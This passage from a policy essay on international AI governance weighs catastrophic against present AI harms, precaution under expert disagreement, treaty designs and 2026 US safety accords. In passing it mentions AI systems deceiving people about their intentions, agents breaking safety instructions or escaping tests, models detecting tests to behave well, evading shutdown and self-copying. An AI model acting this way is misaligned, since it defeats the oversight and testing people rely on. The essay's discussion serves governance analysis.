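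Reviewers had questioned the IPCC's passage on rapid glacier loss before publication, but the authors did not deal with their comments properly. When an Indian government paper disputed such claims in late 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that the authors had not followed IPCC rules on evidence. The claim was never in the summary that governments approved line by line, so their approval did nothing to catch the error. Critics still used the error to attack the whole report.

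In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A 12-member committee under the economist Harold Shapiro published its report, *Climate Change Assessments*, in August. The committee judged the IPCC's process successful overall but recommended major reforms, including a policy on conflicts of interest, stricter handling of sources outside the scientific journals, and a single term for the chair. It wanted the editors overseeing each chapter's review to make sure that authors respond to criticism and reflect genuine controversies. It also found that the IPCC had sometimes expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them.

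The IPCC tightened its guidance on uncertainty later that year and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. It accepted a one-term limit for future chairs, but Pachauri, already in his second term, stayed until 2015.

The reforms seem to have been enough for governments. They kept approving the IPCC's summaries, and at the Paris climate conference in 2015 they invited it to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming. There is less reason to think the review won back the public. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% around the start of 2010, shortly after hackers released climate scientists' emails and before the IPCC admitted the glacier error. It had already risen to 61% by June, two months before the review came out.

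## How much of its work should a body give to catastrophic risk?

An assessment body has a small staff and a deadline, so time spent on catastrophic risk leaves less for other subjects. Experts who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will also disagree about how much time the subject deserves. A modest share is defensible for the UN Panel, but only while the Safety Report covers the subject in detail.

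### The case for concentrating on catastrophe

The main argument for giving catastrophic risk a large share of the work is the number of people who could die. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, even if progress is slow. With roughly 8 billion people alive, that amounts to at least 16 million expected deaths (2% of 800 million). Even a 0.1% chance would amount to at least 800,000. Societies can also learn from most technological accidents, but they may not get another chance after a catastrophe this large.

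Supporters of a narrow focus can also argue that other institutions neglect catastrophic risk. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote about jobs, schools and national AI strategies, it could draw on work by the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the International Labour Organization, UNESCO and the UN's trade and development agency. These institutions would keep studying those topics if the Panel did not exist. No institution of that size studies whether people could lose control of AI.

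The neglect is less severe than in 2023, though. Besides the Safety Report, there is *AI Deception*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board on systems that mislead people about their own knowledge or intentions. The board warns that tools for detecting such behaviour are not keeping pace.

Catastrophic risk could easily fill a body's time. Pouget and colleagues think that even an assessment limited to advanced AI would be hard to keep current, partly because its authors would have to negotiate with companies for data.

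The argument from scale shows that reducing the risk would be worth a great deal, but not that another report would reduce it. If twenty more pages on loss of control changed no government's decisions, all 16 million expected deaths would remain. That figure also depends on estimates that nobody can check.

### The case for putting present harms first

Other harms from AI are already happening. The Panel cites an estimate that people have manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South to make sexualised deepfakes. It also describes errors in machine translation for Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. One error turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A health ministry can act on findings like these without predicting what AI will be able to do in 2040.

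Many governments also worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most extreme dangers. Pouget and colleagues expected a report on advanced AI alone to frustrate such governments, including those of China and France as well as low-income countries. This was a judgement by researchers in 2024, not a poll of states, but the figures on participation make it plausible. According to the Panel, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports that Ressa complained at the July launch that very few companies and countries are making the choices that matter most for humanity. Other countries could see an agenda built around the fears of frontier AI researchers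 as another choice made without them.

But some developing countries do see safety as their concern. In November 2026 Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Panel had published its brief on AI capacity shortly before. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel argued that countries can build narrower systems or adapt openly available models to local needs, and so "sidestep many AI risks" while preparing to share in the benefits.

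Inequality and catastrophic risk are also connected. The Panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage. A pathogen made with AI's help would probably kill the most people where hospitals are weakest.

The evidence on present harms is firmer than the evidence on catastrophe, but still mixed in places. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Most such studies come from rich countries, although two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. If anything, this strengthens the case for the Panel to work on present harms, because an international body is well placed to identify gaps in the research.

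### Did the UN Panel get its priorities wrong?

Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers inequality and the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They observe that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they are concerned that the Panel never explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects the subjects' importance or the Panel's membership.

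The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives little space to catastrophic risk. Three of its eight main findings concern the few companies and countries that build frontier AI, the neglect of most languages, and unequal capacity. Together they fill between four and five pages. The finding on AI agents takes up less than two pages, and loss of control is one of its nine points. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice before the list of references.

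Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case about frontier AI. The Panel says that general-purpose systems are the main topic of its report, and it gives discrimination by existing systems only a few short passages. Pouget and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in the interim Safety Report, which left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition although both already had large effects on society. But the Safety Report's mandate covered only advanced AI, a limit that the UN Panel's mandate does not have.

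Publicity may have shaped the impression that catastrophic risk dominates the Panel's work. The Panel's press release quoted Bengio on catastrophic harm, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) repeated the quotation. But IPS gave much of its article to unequal access and concentrated power, and Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* opened by warning that countries will not share the benefits fairly without investment and cooperation. A reader's idea of the Panel's priorities could therefore depend on which article they read.

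The complaint about method is sound regardless of the page count, because the Panel doesn't explain how it chose which opportunities and risks to focus on. It says only that they are "some of the most pressing".

### What breadth buys and what it costs

Covering catastrophe as one part of a broad report has clear advantages. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel to cover opportunities as well as risks, so the Panel couldn't confine itself to catastrophe even if all 40 members wanted to. Governments that see their own concerns in a report are more likely to read the rest of it. A broad mandate also lets a body change its emphasis. For example, the Panel published its brief on loss of control less than three months after leaving that subject off its list of likely topics.

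Pouget and colleagues describe the drawbacks of a broad scope. It makes it harder to work quickly and gives states more to disagree about, and a dispute over one subject can derail the whole process. A report that tries to appeal to every audience may also lose coherence. A narrow report avoids these problems but may achieve little, because the governments whose cooperation it needs may feel ignored.

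Pouget and colleagues thought the United States and Britain might object if a broad report diluted the discussion of risk, but American priorities soon changed. Bommasani contrasts two vice presidents' speeches at AI summits. In 2023, Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. A body that chose its subjects to suit the most powerful government would have had to reverse its priorities within 15 months.

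### Two reports, as proposed and as built

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single report could satisfy everyone and proposed two. The UN would publish a broad report on AI's benefits and risks every few years. Governments would help write it, as they do at the IPCC, partly because the negotiation would build relationships and a willingness to act. The second report would cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text and publish it at least once a year. They could also attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to politicise.

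The UN could sign a memorandum asking for the yearly report as an input to its own work, and the two bodies could share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but neither would have to wait for the other to publish. Pouget and colleagues also warned the UN not to rely on the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, because states that felt excluded from it might then reject the UN's report too.

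The independent report had three candidate hosts. The OECD had the best record of producing yearly technical reports, but its members are mostly rich countries. The International Science Council was more inclusive but had less secure funding. The network of national AI safety institutes had close ties to the industry but few members, and China was not among them.

| | Proposed in 2024 | In place in 2026 |
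|---|---|---|
| Broad report | Governments help write it, every few years | The UN Panel's members decide the text, every year |
| Narrow report | Independent academics, at least yearly, with a permanent international home | The Safety Report has an independent chair and appears about yearly, with a British and Canadian secretariat for now |
| Connection | A formal agreement, shared advisers and joint events | The bodies share members, and the Panel cites the Safety Report |

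The subjects are divided much as Pouget and colleagues suggested, but the political work is not. They warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. The General Assembly then created a very similar process. The Panel's brief treatment of catastrophe in July supports the warning about dilution. The warning about legitimacy is harder to judge, because governments have had only one Global Dialogue in which to use the Panel's findings.

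At least five of the UN Panel's 40 members, including Bengio, also contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. This overlap makes it easier to avoid duplication, but when both bodies warn about loss of control, a sceptical government has reason not to count the warnings as independent. Choosing different people to lead the two bodies would help.

### Work that needs no agreement about catastrophe

Some work is useful whatever the chance of a catastrophe. Bommasani argues that researchers who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on how to measure it, and wants the NeurIPS conference to organise the effort.

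One of Bommasani's examples is the choice of tests. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their riskiest general-purpose models with standard methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on what that is. They could try to agree on which tests give consistent results, which measure what they are supposed to, and what each costs to run. Even if no test of a model's usefulness to bioterrorists won general support, researchers and regulators would learn what they still had to develop.

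The other example is the threshold at which a rule starts to apply. An executive order issued by US President Biden required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers think such thresholds can work well, some consider computing power a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures. Training compute is easy to measure but may indicate little about danger. Data on how people use a model after its release are more informative, though harder to collect. Researchers can compare these measures, or propose new ones, without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

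The same is true of incident reporting. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and MIT maintain independent incident databases. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed practices from other high-risk industries. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage risk partly through incident reports, but that these practices may not be enough as AI agents become more capable. A common reporting form could record both a dangerous mistranslation in a clinic and an agent that escaped from a test. The same records could help people who see AI as a tool find bugs and people who fear a catastrophe spot early signs of one.

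AI systems are hard to measure well, for reasons that have little to do with the dispute over catastrophe. The Panel explains in its July report that models may have memorised the answers to published tests, and that many models now get almost perfect scores, so the tests can't be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Tests that put an agent to work in a realistic environment are more informative but cost much more than question-and-answer tests. Some methods also require access to a model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack.

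Bommasani gives several answers to the view that AI researchers are too divided for this work. The weakest is that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, but reached consensus through sustained effort at the IPCC. Climate scientists had in fact agreed on a good deal at Villach before the IPCC existed, and they agreed on more later because the evidence improved.

People who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, many experts now accept that openly released models should be judged by their "marginal" risk, the danger they add to what people could already do with other tools. They still disagree about how large that risk is, but they know which experiments would help them estimate it.

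Bommasani also worries that parallel attempts to build consensus will fragment it, whereas Pouget and colleagues want several bodies to work in parallel. Each view makes sense for a different kind of work. Two reports can describe the debate about catastrophe differently without doing much harm, but two rival testing standards would let companies choose the easier one.

### Does better measurement settle the question of focus?

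Gathering more data mostly postpones the question, because somebody still has to decide what to measure first. Testing whether an agent can evade shutdown requires different specialists from testing whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Tigrinya, and the two projects may compete for the same money. The question returns when a body sets thresholds, because a test score can't trigger a rule until someone decides how much danger is acceptable. Better data may not bring sceptics and worried experts together either. In their 2023 adversarial collaboration, answering one of the most promising questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them.

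Postponing the question is still worthwhile because incident records and reliable tests take years to build, and a body will need them whichever risks it later puts first. But a panel may keep to measurement because it is uncontroversial, and never tell governments what the results imply about a catastrophe. Bommasani concedes that a search for consensus can crowd out extreme possibilities.

### A rule for dividing the work

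It would be better for a body to use a risk's severity, the strength of the evidence, the value of further research and neglect by others each for a different decision than to score them and multiply the scores. If the scores were multiplied, thin evidence would count against the risks that most need study, and one enormous severity score could outweigh everything else.

A body should choose which risks to cover by their severity, giving at least a short section every year to any risk that could cause a catastrophe or is already doing serious harm to many people. The content of that section should depend on the strength of the evidence. The body should report findings where the evidence is firm, and set out the dispute and what might resolve it where the evidence is thin. It should spend any remaining time on new work that is most likely to change a decision and that nobody else is doing.

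Here is how the UN Panel might apply the rule to two risks.

| | Permanent loss of control | AI-generated sexual abuse images of children |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Could harm all of humanity irreversibly | Seriously harms many children now |
| Strength of evidence | Firm that agents sometimes break safety instructions, thin on whether people could lose control for good | Firm. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 |
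| Value of further research | High if it shows whether safeguards will work on more capable agents | High on which safeguards work, low on whether the problem exists |
| Work by others | The Safety Report covers it in depth | The Internet Watch Foundation and others already track cases |

The Panel would give both risks a section every year. On loss of control, it would summarise the Safety Report, describe the disagreement and spend any extra time on questions that matter particularly to the UN's wider membership. For example, the September brief warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders, and a country without AI companies needs to know what it could do about that.

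The Panel could use its planned brief on child safety to examine safeguards for openly released models, which offenders can retrain on abuse images. It wouldn't need to count cases of such images again. By the Panel's own account, developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of these models after release. Research on safeguards that survive retraining would also help against people who want to make weapons, so even members who care mostly about catastrophe should give it extra time.

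If the Panel had 12 months of a researcher's time for these two risks, it might reserve two months for each risk's yearly section, then spend five of the remaining eight on safeguards for open models and three on incidents that cross borders. Other members could defend a different split. Members should rate the risks privately before discussing them, and the Panel should publish the ratings. This would address much of Tucker and colleagues' complaint about unexplained priorities.

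By the same rule, the Safety Report could give nearly all its time to loss of control, because child-protection organisations already work on abuse images and few bodies can match the report's technical depth on advanced AI. If the Safety Report lost its funding, the UN Panel should move most of those eight months to loss of control.

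## Can a body set rules or inspect before experts agree?

An international body could probably set some rules for AI while experts still disagree about catastrophic risk, as long as the rules are cheap to follow or useful for other reasons. Governments are much less likely to accept expensive limits or intrusive inspections. Expert consensus would help persuade them, but an experiment on how groups respond to a catastrophic danger suggests it would not be enough.

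### Why states might refuse

A government loses little by receiving a report it doesn't believe, but a body that sets rules or carries out inspections might require it to delay a profitable AI model or admit foreign inspectors to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. A government that considers the danger imaginary has no reason to accept such terms. Even one that takes the danger seriously may refuse if it suspects that its rivals don't, because it would fall behind while they carried on.

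States that admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already accept that nuclear bombs work. An AI inspectorate would need similar access to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened and that most surveyed researchers think probably won't happen.

Rules without broad support are also easy to block or undo. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Newsom's demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and members of Congress who had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from such models. Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto, but the state of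 the evidence gave him a respectable one.

### An experiment with an unknown threshold

The best experimental evidence that uncertainty can make cooperation fail comes from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012). In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game for real money in groups of ten. The game represented climate negotiations, but the players didn't know that.

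Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, a "catastrophe" cost every player €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In some versions, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold or both after the players had contributed.

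| Threshold | Loss per player | Average chips in the pool | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, but none of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold avoided the catastrophe. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

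This happens because a player gains by cheating when the threshold is uncertain, but not when it is known. Suppose the threshold is 150 and each of the ten players has promised 15 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but causes the catastrophe and loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. The chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer spends €1 to gain €0.20. The group gains €2, but €1.80 of it goes to the other nine players.

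Players who didn't know the threshold also proposed higher group targets, averaging about 166 chips compared with about 150 in the other games, and broke more of their pledges. Roughly four in five contributed less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where countries agreed on a limit of 2°C and pledged too little to meet it.

Barrett and Dannenberg later varied the width of the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that groups tended to succeed when the uncertainty was small and fail when it was large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Even with a known threshold, treaties tend to fail if avoiding the catastrophe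 is worth little more than it costs, according to the theory behind the experiment, which Barrett (2012) sets out in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*.

### Which kind of uncertainty does AI have?

AI mostly resembles the games with an unknown threshold. Experts disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but the experiment suggests that governments could cooperate despite this. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people could lose control of it for good. The students at least knew that a threshold existed and that it lay between 100 and 200. Some AI researchers doubt that such a point exists, and those who believe in it can't say where it is.

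The players in the failed groups agreed about the danger, so their failure is weaker evidence than it seems that agreement must come first. All ten knew the range of the uncertain threshold and could watch the wheel spin, yet cooperation still collapsed. If every AI researcher agreed tomorrow on a 5% chance of catastrophe but could not say which system would be too dangerous, governments would have much the same temptation to cheat. To remove it, researchers would have to work out where the danger begins, which is much harder than agreeing that it exists.

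The game also differs from AI in ways that affect the result. It had ten equal players, who met once and couldn't punish each other. Only a few countries and companies can build the most advanced AI, so fewer parties would have to cooperate. But each has more to gain from racing ahead than a student in the game had from keeping a few euros.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that negotiators should rely less on fear of the threshold and more on other incentives. The Montreal Protocol on ozone, for example, restricted trade with countries that didn't join. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships set technical standards for oil tankers, and each country had more reason to adopt them as others did.

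A small change to the game shows why such incentives can work. Suppose each player had to pay a fine of €1 for every chip they held back. Buying a chip would then cost no more than withholding it, and the buyer would also receive at least €0.05 from the pool. Everyone would do best by contributing, wherever the threshold lay, but somebody would have to count the chips and collect the fines. Trade measures can likewise take the place of a shared fear, but governments still need a way to detect violations. For AI, that means inspectors and some leverage over states that refuse them, such as control of the supply of advanced computer chips.

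### Does international law already require action?

The precautionary principle is the main legal argument for acting before experts agree. Many environmental treaties use a version under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible harm may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay. The parties to the 1992 climate convention accepted that "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing precautions, but added that the precautions should be cost-effective. Under the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a country may refuse to import a genetically modified organism even if the evidence of harm is incomplete.

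Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because of the danger of human extinction. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but say experts generally agree it isn't zero. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so it applies beyond the environment. Human rights law obliges states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing them. In their view, these rules together require states to reduce the risk without waiting for certainty.

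If this argument is right, a government couldn't excuse inaction by pointing to divided experts. But its central legal step is disputed. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on a European ban on hormone-treated beef, declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. A duty to regulate would also leave open whether to require safety tests, limit computing power or ban superintelligence, and no court could readily make the United States or China do any of these.

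A more general objection is that precaution can justify nearly anything. Almost any technology could conceivably cause a disaster, and so could almost any restriction on technology. Slowing AI down might delay a treatment for cancer or let a more reckless developer take the lead. Someone who fears those outcomes can demand precautions against regulation. Casper and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are also sceptical of numerical estimates, as opponents of the precautionary principle.

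The objection defeats a rule to avoid any possible catastrophe. It is weaker against the climate convention's version, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse not to act and still requires them to consider the cost.

### How much is a precaution worth?

To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, a government only needs to know whether the probability of a catastrophe is above a certain level, not the exact probability. That level depends on what the precaution costs.

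Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and a measure that costs *C* would remove a share *r* of that loss. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the measure prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L* on average, so it is worth taking if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

Suppose *L* is 10,000 and *r* is 0.1, so the measure would save 1,000 if the catastrophe were certain. One expert puts its probability at 0.2% and another at 20%.

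| Cost of the measure | Worth taking if the probability exceeds | Expert at 0.2% | Expert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | In favour | In favour |
| 10 | 1% | Against | In favour |
| 300 | 30% | Against | Against |

The measure is worth 2 to the first expert and 200 to the second. Both will accept it if it costs less than 2 and reject it if it costs more than 200, so their disagreement matters only for costs in between. That range is wide, though, and most proposals to slow AI down probably fall within it.

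Experts can also disagree about *r*. If the first expert thinks AI companies would easily fool the inspectors, so that the measure would remove only 1% of the loss, even a cost of 1 would require a probability above 1%. That expert would therefore reject a measure whose cost had seemed low enough for everyone to accept. *r* can even be negative. Someone who thinks a pause would let a more dangerous developer take the lead will like the pause less as their estimate of the danger rises.

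The formula can also lead to excessive precaution. If *L* is 10 million instead of 10,000, the measure that costs 10 is worth taking at any probability above 0.001%. Someone who treats extinction as an almost infinite loss can justify almost any measure. A government can limit this problem by applying the same arithmetic to the dangers the measure itself creates, and by choosing the cheapest measure that reduces the risk by the same amount.

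### When does it pay to wait?

In the example so far, the government must decide now. If it can wait, it may learn enough to avoid an unnecessary measure.

If the government puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, the measure that costs 10 has an average benefit of 20, so acting now yields a net gain of 10. But suppose a year of research would show that the probability is really either 8% or zero, with a one-in-four chance that it is 8%. A government that waited would adopt the measure only if the probability turned out to be 8%, when the benefit would be 80 and the net gain 70. Waiting would therefore gain a quarter of 70 on average, or 17.5, which is better than acting now.

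The answer changes if the measure works less well after a year. By then, developers may have published models that nobody can recall. If the measure removes only half as much of the loss, it gains 40 after bad news instead of 80, and waiting is worth a quarter of 30, or 7.5. In that case, the government should act immediately. Because a catastrophe is irreversible, critics of delay are right that proof may come too late to use.

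Rules can be hard to reverse too. An agency may outlive its purpose, and a country that gives up its lead in AI may not regain it. The option to cancel a measure is therefore valuable. Suppose the government pays 2 in the first year and can cancel the remaining 8 if the news is good. It then pays 4 on average (2 plus a quarter of 8) and keeps the full protection worth 20.

| Choice | Average net gain |
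|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to cancel | 10 |
| Wait a year, if the measure will work just as well | 17.5 |
| Wait a year, if the measure will work half as well | 7.5 |
| Act now, with the option to cancel | 16 |

A government that starts with a measure it can cancel does nearly as well as it would by waiting, even under the conditions that most favor waiting, and it doesn't have to guess how much protection it would lose by delaying. The parties to the ozone treaty similarly kept the freedom to revise it.

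The example optimistically assumes that one year of research settles the question. The 2023 adversarial collaboration suggests that real evidence would narrow the disagreement much more slowly. If a year of waiting produces no new evidence, the government gains nothing and may lose half its protection. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether anyone will gather useful evidence in the meantime, and companies hold much of that evidence.

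### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that when evidence is weak, governments should make rules that produce more evidence. Companies reveal what suits them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and they can't observe an unprecedented disaster in advance. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions safely before it exploded on its tenth launch.

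They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of older industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong. People have also asked for better evidence of dangers that turned out not to exist, and those cases are less famous.

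The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them keep records or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process regulation.

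They list 15 process measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. None requires a government to decide which risks are real. In February 2025, by their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five more. Britain had adopted only one, a national AI institute.

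Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. It held that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues call its proposed research milestones "unworkably vague" and object that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. The article's website later added a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

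In July 2025, Bommasani and a partly different group of coauthors published a fuller account in *Science*, titled *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They still wanted evidence to guide policy, but also argued that policy should help produce evidence faster. They suggested that governments encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Each of these proposals is similar to one on Casper and colleagues' list.

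Despite their dispute, the two groups therefore agree that drastic measures need stronger evidence than modest ones, and both want rules that make AI companies reveal more. They differ mainly in the danger they emphasise. Bommasani's group worries that governments will commit themselves too early, while Casper's worries that companies will use the demand for evidence to delay any rules at all.

California's experience fits this common ground. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The dispute about catastrophic risk was unresolved, but a law centred on disclosure was easier to accept. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world.

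Process rules can be burdensome, though. Casper and colleagues reasonably say that a registration rule covering too many companies would create some unnecessary paperwork. International inspection is also a process measure, but a state that admits foreign inspectors to its data centres risks far more than paperwork. Records also don't stop a dangerous system unless somebody acts on them.

### What proposed treaties assume

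Governments have already concluded one binding treaty on AI without agreeing about catastrophic risk. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters deliberately kept the principles general, and Druzin and colleagues criticize it for not specifically addressing extinction risk. That omission probably made the treaty easier to conclude.

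Proposals to prevent catastrophe have to deal with the disagreement more directly. Under a conditional treaty, states would promise to restrict AI development if an agreed warning sign appeared, such as a system that can copy itself and evade shutdown. Sceptics can join because they don't expect the warning sign to appear. In the example above, the expert at 0.2% rejected a measure that cost 10 because it was worth only 2. Suppose this expert sees a 5% chance of the warning sign and thinks it would come before any catastrophe. The promise then has an average cost of 0.5 (5% of 10) but is still worth 2, so the expert should accept it.

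States would still have to agree on what counts as the sign and who checks for it. A developer might avoid running the test, a model might detect the test and behave well, or the sign might come too late. But negotiators can define a legal threshold precisely, which they can't do for the point where the danger actually begins. If crossing the legal threshold were sure to bring a penalty, states would have a reason to respect it even if they disagreed about the danger beyond it.

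Sceptics would find a halt on superintelligence much harder to accept, because its burdens would begin immediately. Scher and colleagues drafted such an agreement, which would limit the size of AI training runs, ban some research and track advanced chips to verify compliance. They think the danger justifies these measures before experts reach consensus, but they concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.

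The 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe reverses the burden of proof. The ban would stay in place while experts remained as divided as they are now, so a minority of worried researchers could prolong it indefinitely. A minority of sceptics could likewise prevent a ban if governments required consensus before imposing one.

| Agreement | When it would restrict AI | What experts would have to agree on |
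|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (adopted) | Now, through general principles | Nothing about catastrophe |
| Conditional treaty | After a warning sign | What the sign is and how to test for it |
| Halt drafted by Scher and colleagues | Now | Nothing before the halt begins |
| Prohibition in the 2025 call | Now | That superintelligence is safe, before the ban ends |

### Rule-making in 2026

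The United States debated rules for AI in the autumn of 2026 while experts remained divided. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. Politicians were less eager. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington", and White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported mixed reactions from policymakers around the world.

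On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding", so in practice it is voluntary.

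The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are partly meant to keep models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways.

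The people behind the accord did not have to agree on how great the danger was. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thinks a catastrophe is a serious possibility, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, so those failures seem to have done more to bring it about than any agreement among researchers.

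The accord is still weak evidence of what an international body could do. Only American companies signed it, they choose their own auditors, and it gives the government no new power to stop them. The measure they accepted costs about 1 in the terms of the earlier example.

Amodei's next proposals are more demanding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky.

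The first three elements would mostly produce evidence, so a sceptic could support them to find out whether the worries are unfounded. The last two would restrict development, so support for them depends much more on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Amodei nevertheless opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also rejects the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because he thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern it. On that view, governments should argue less about *p* and more about *r*, the share of the danger that a given rule would remove.

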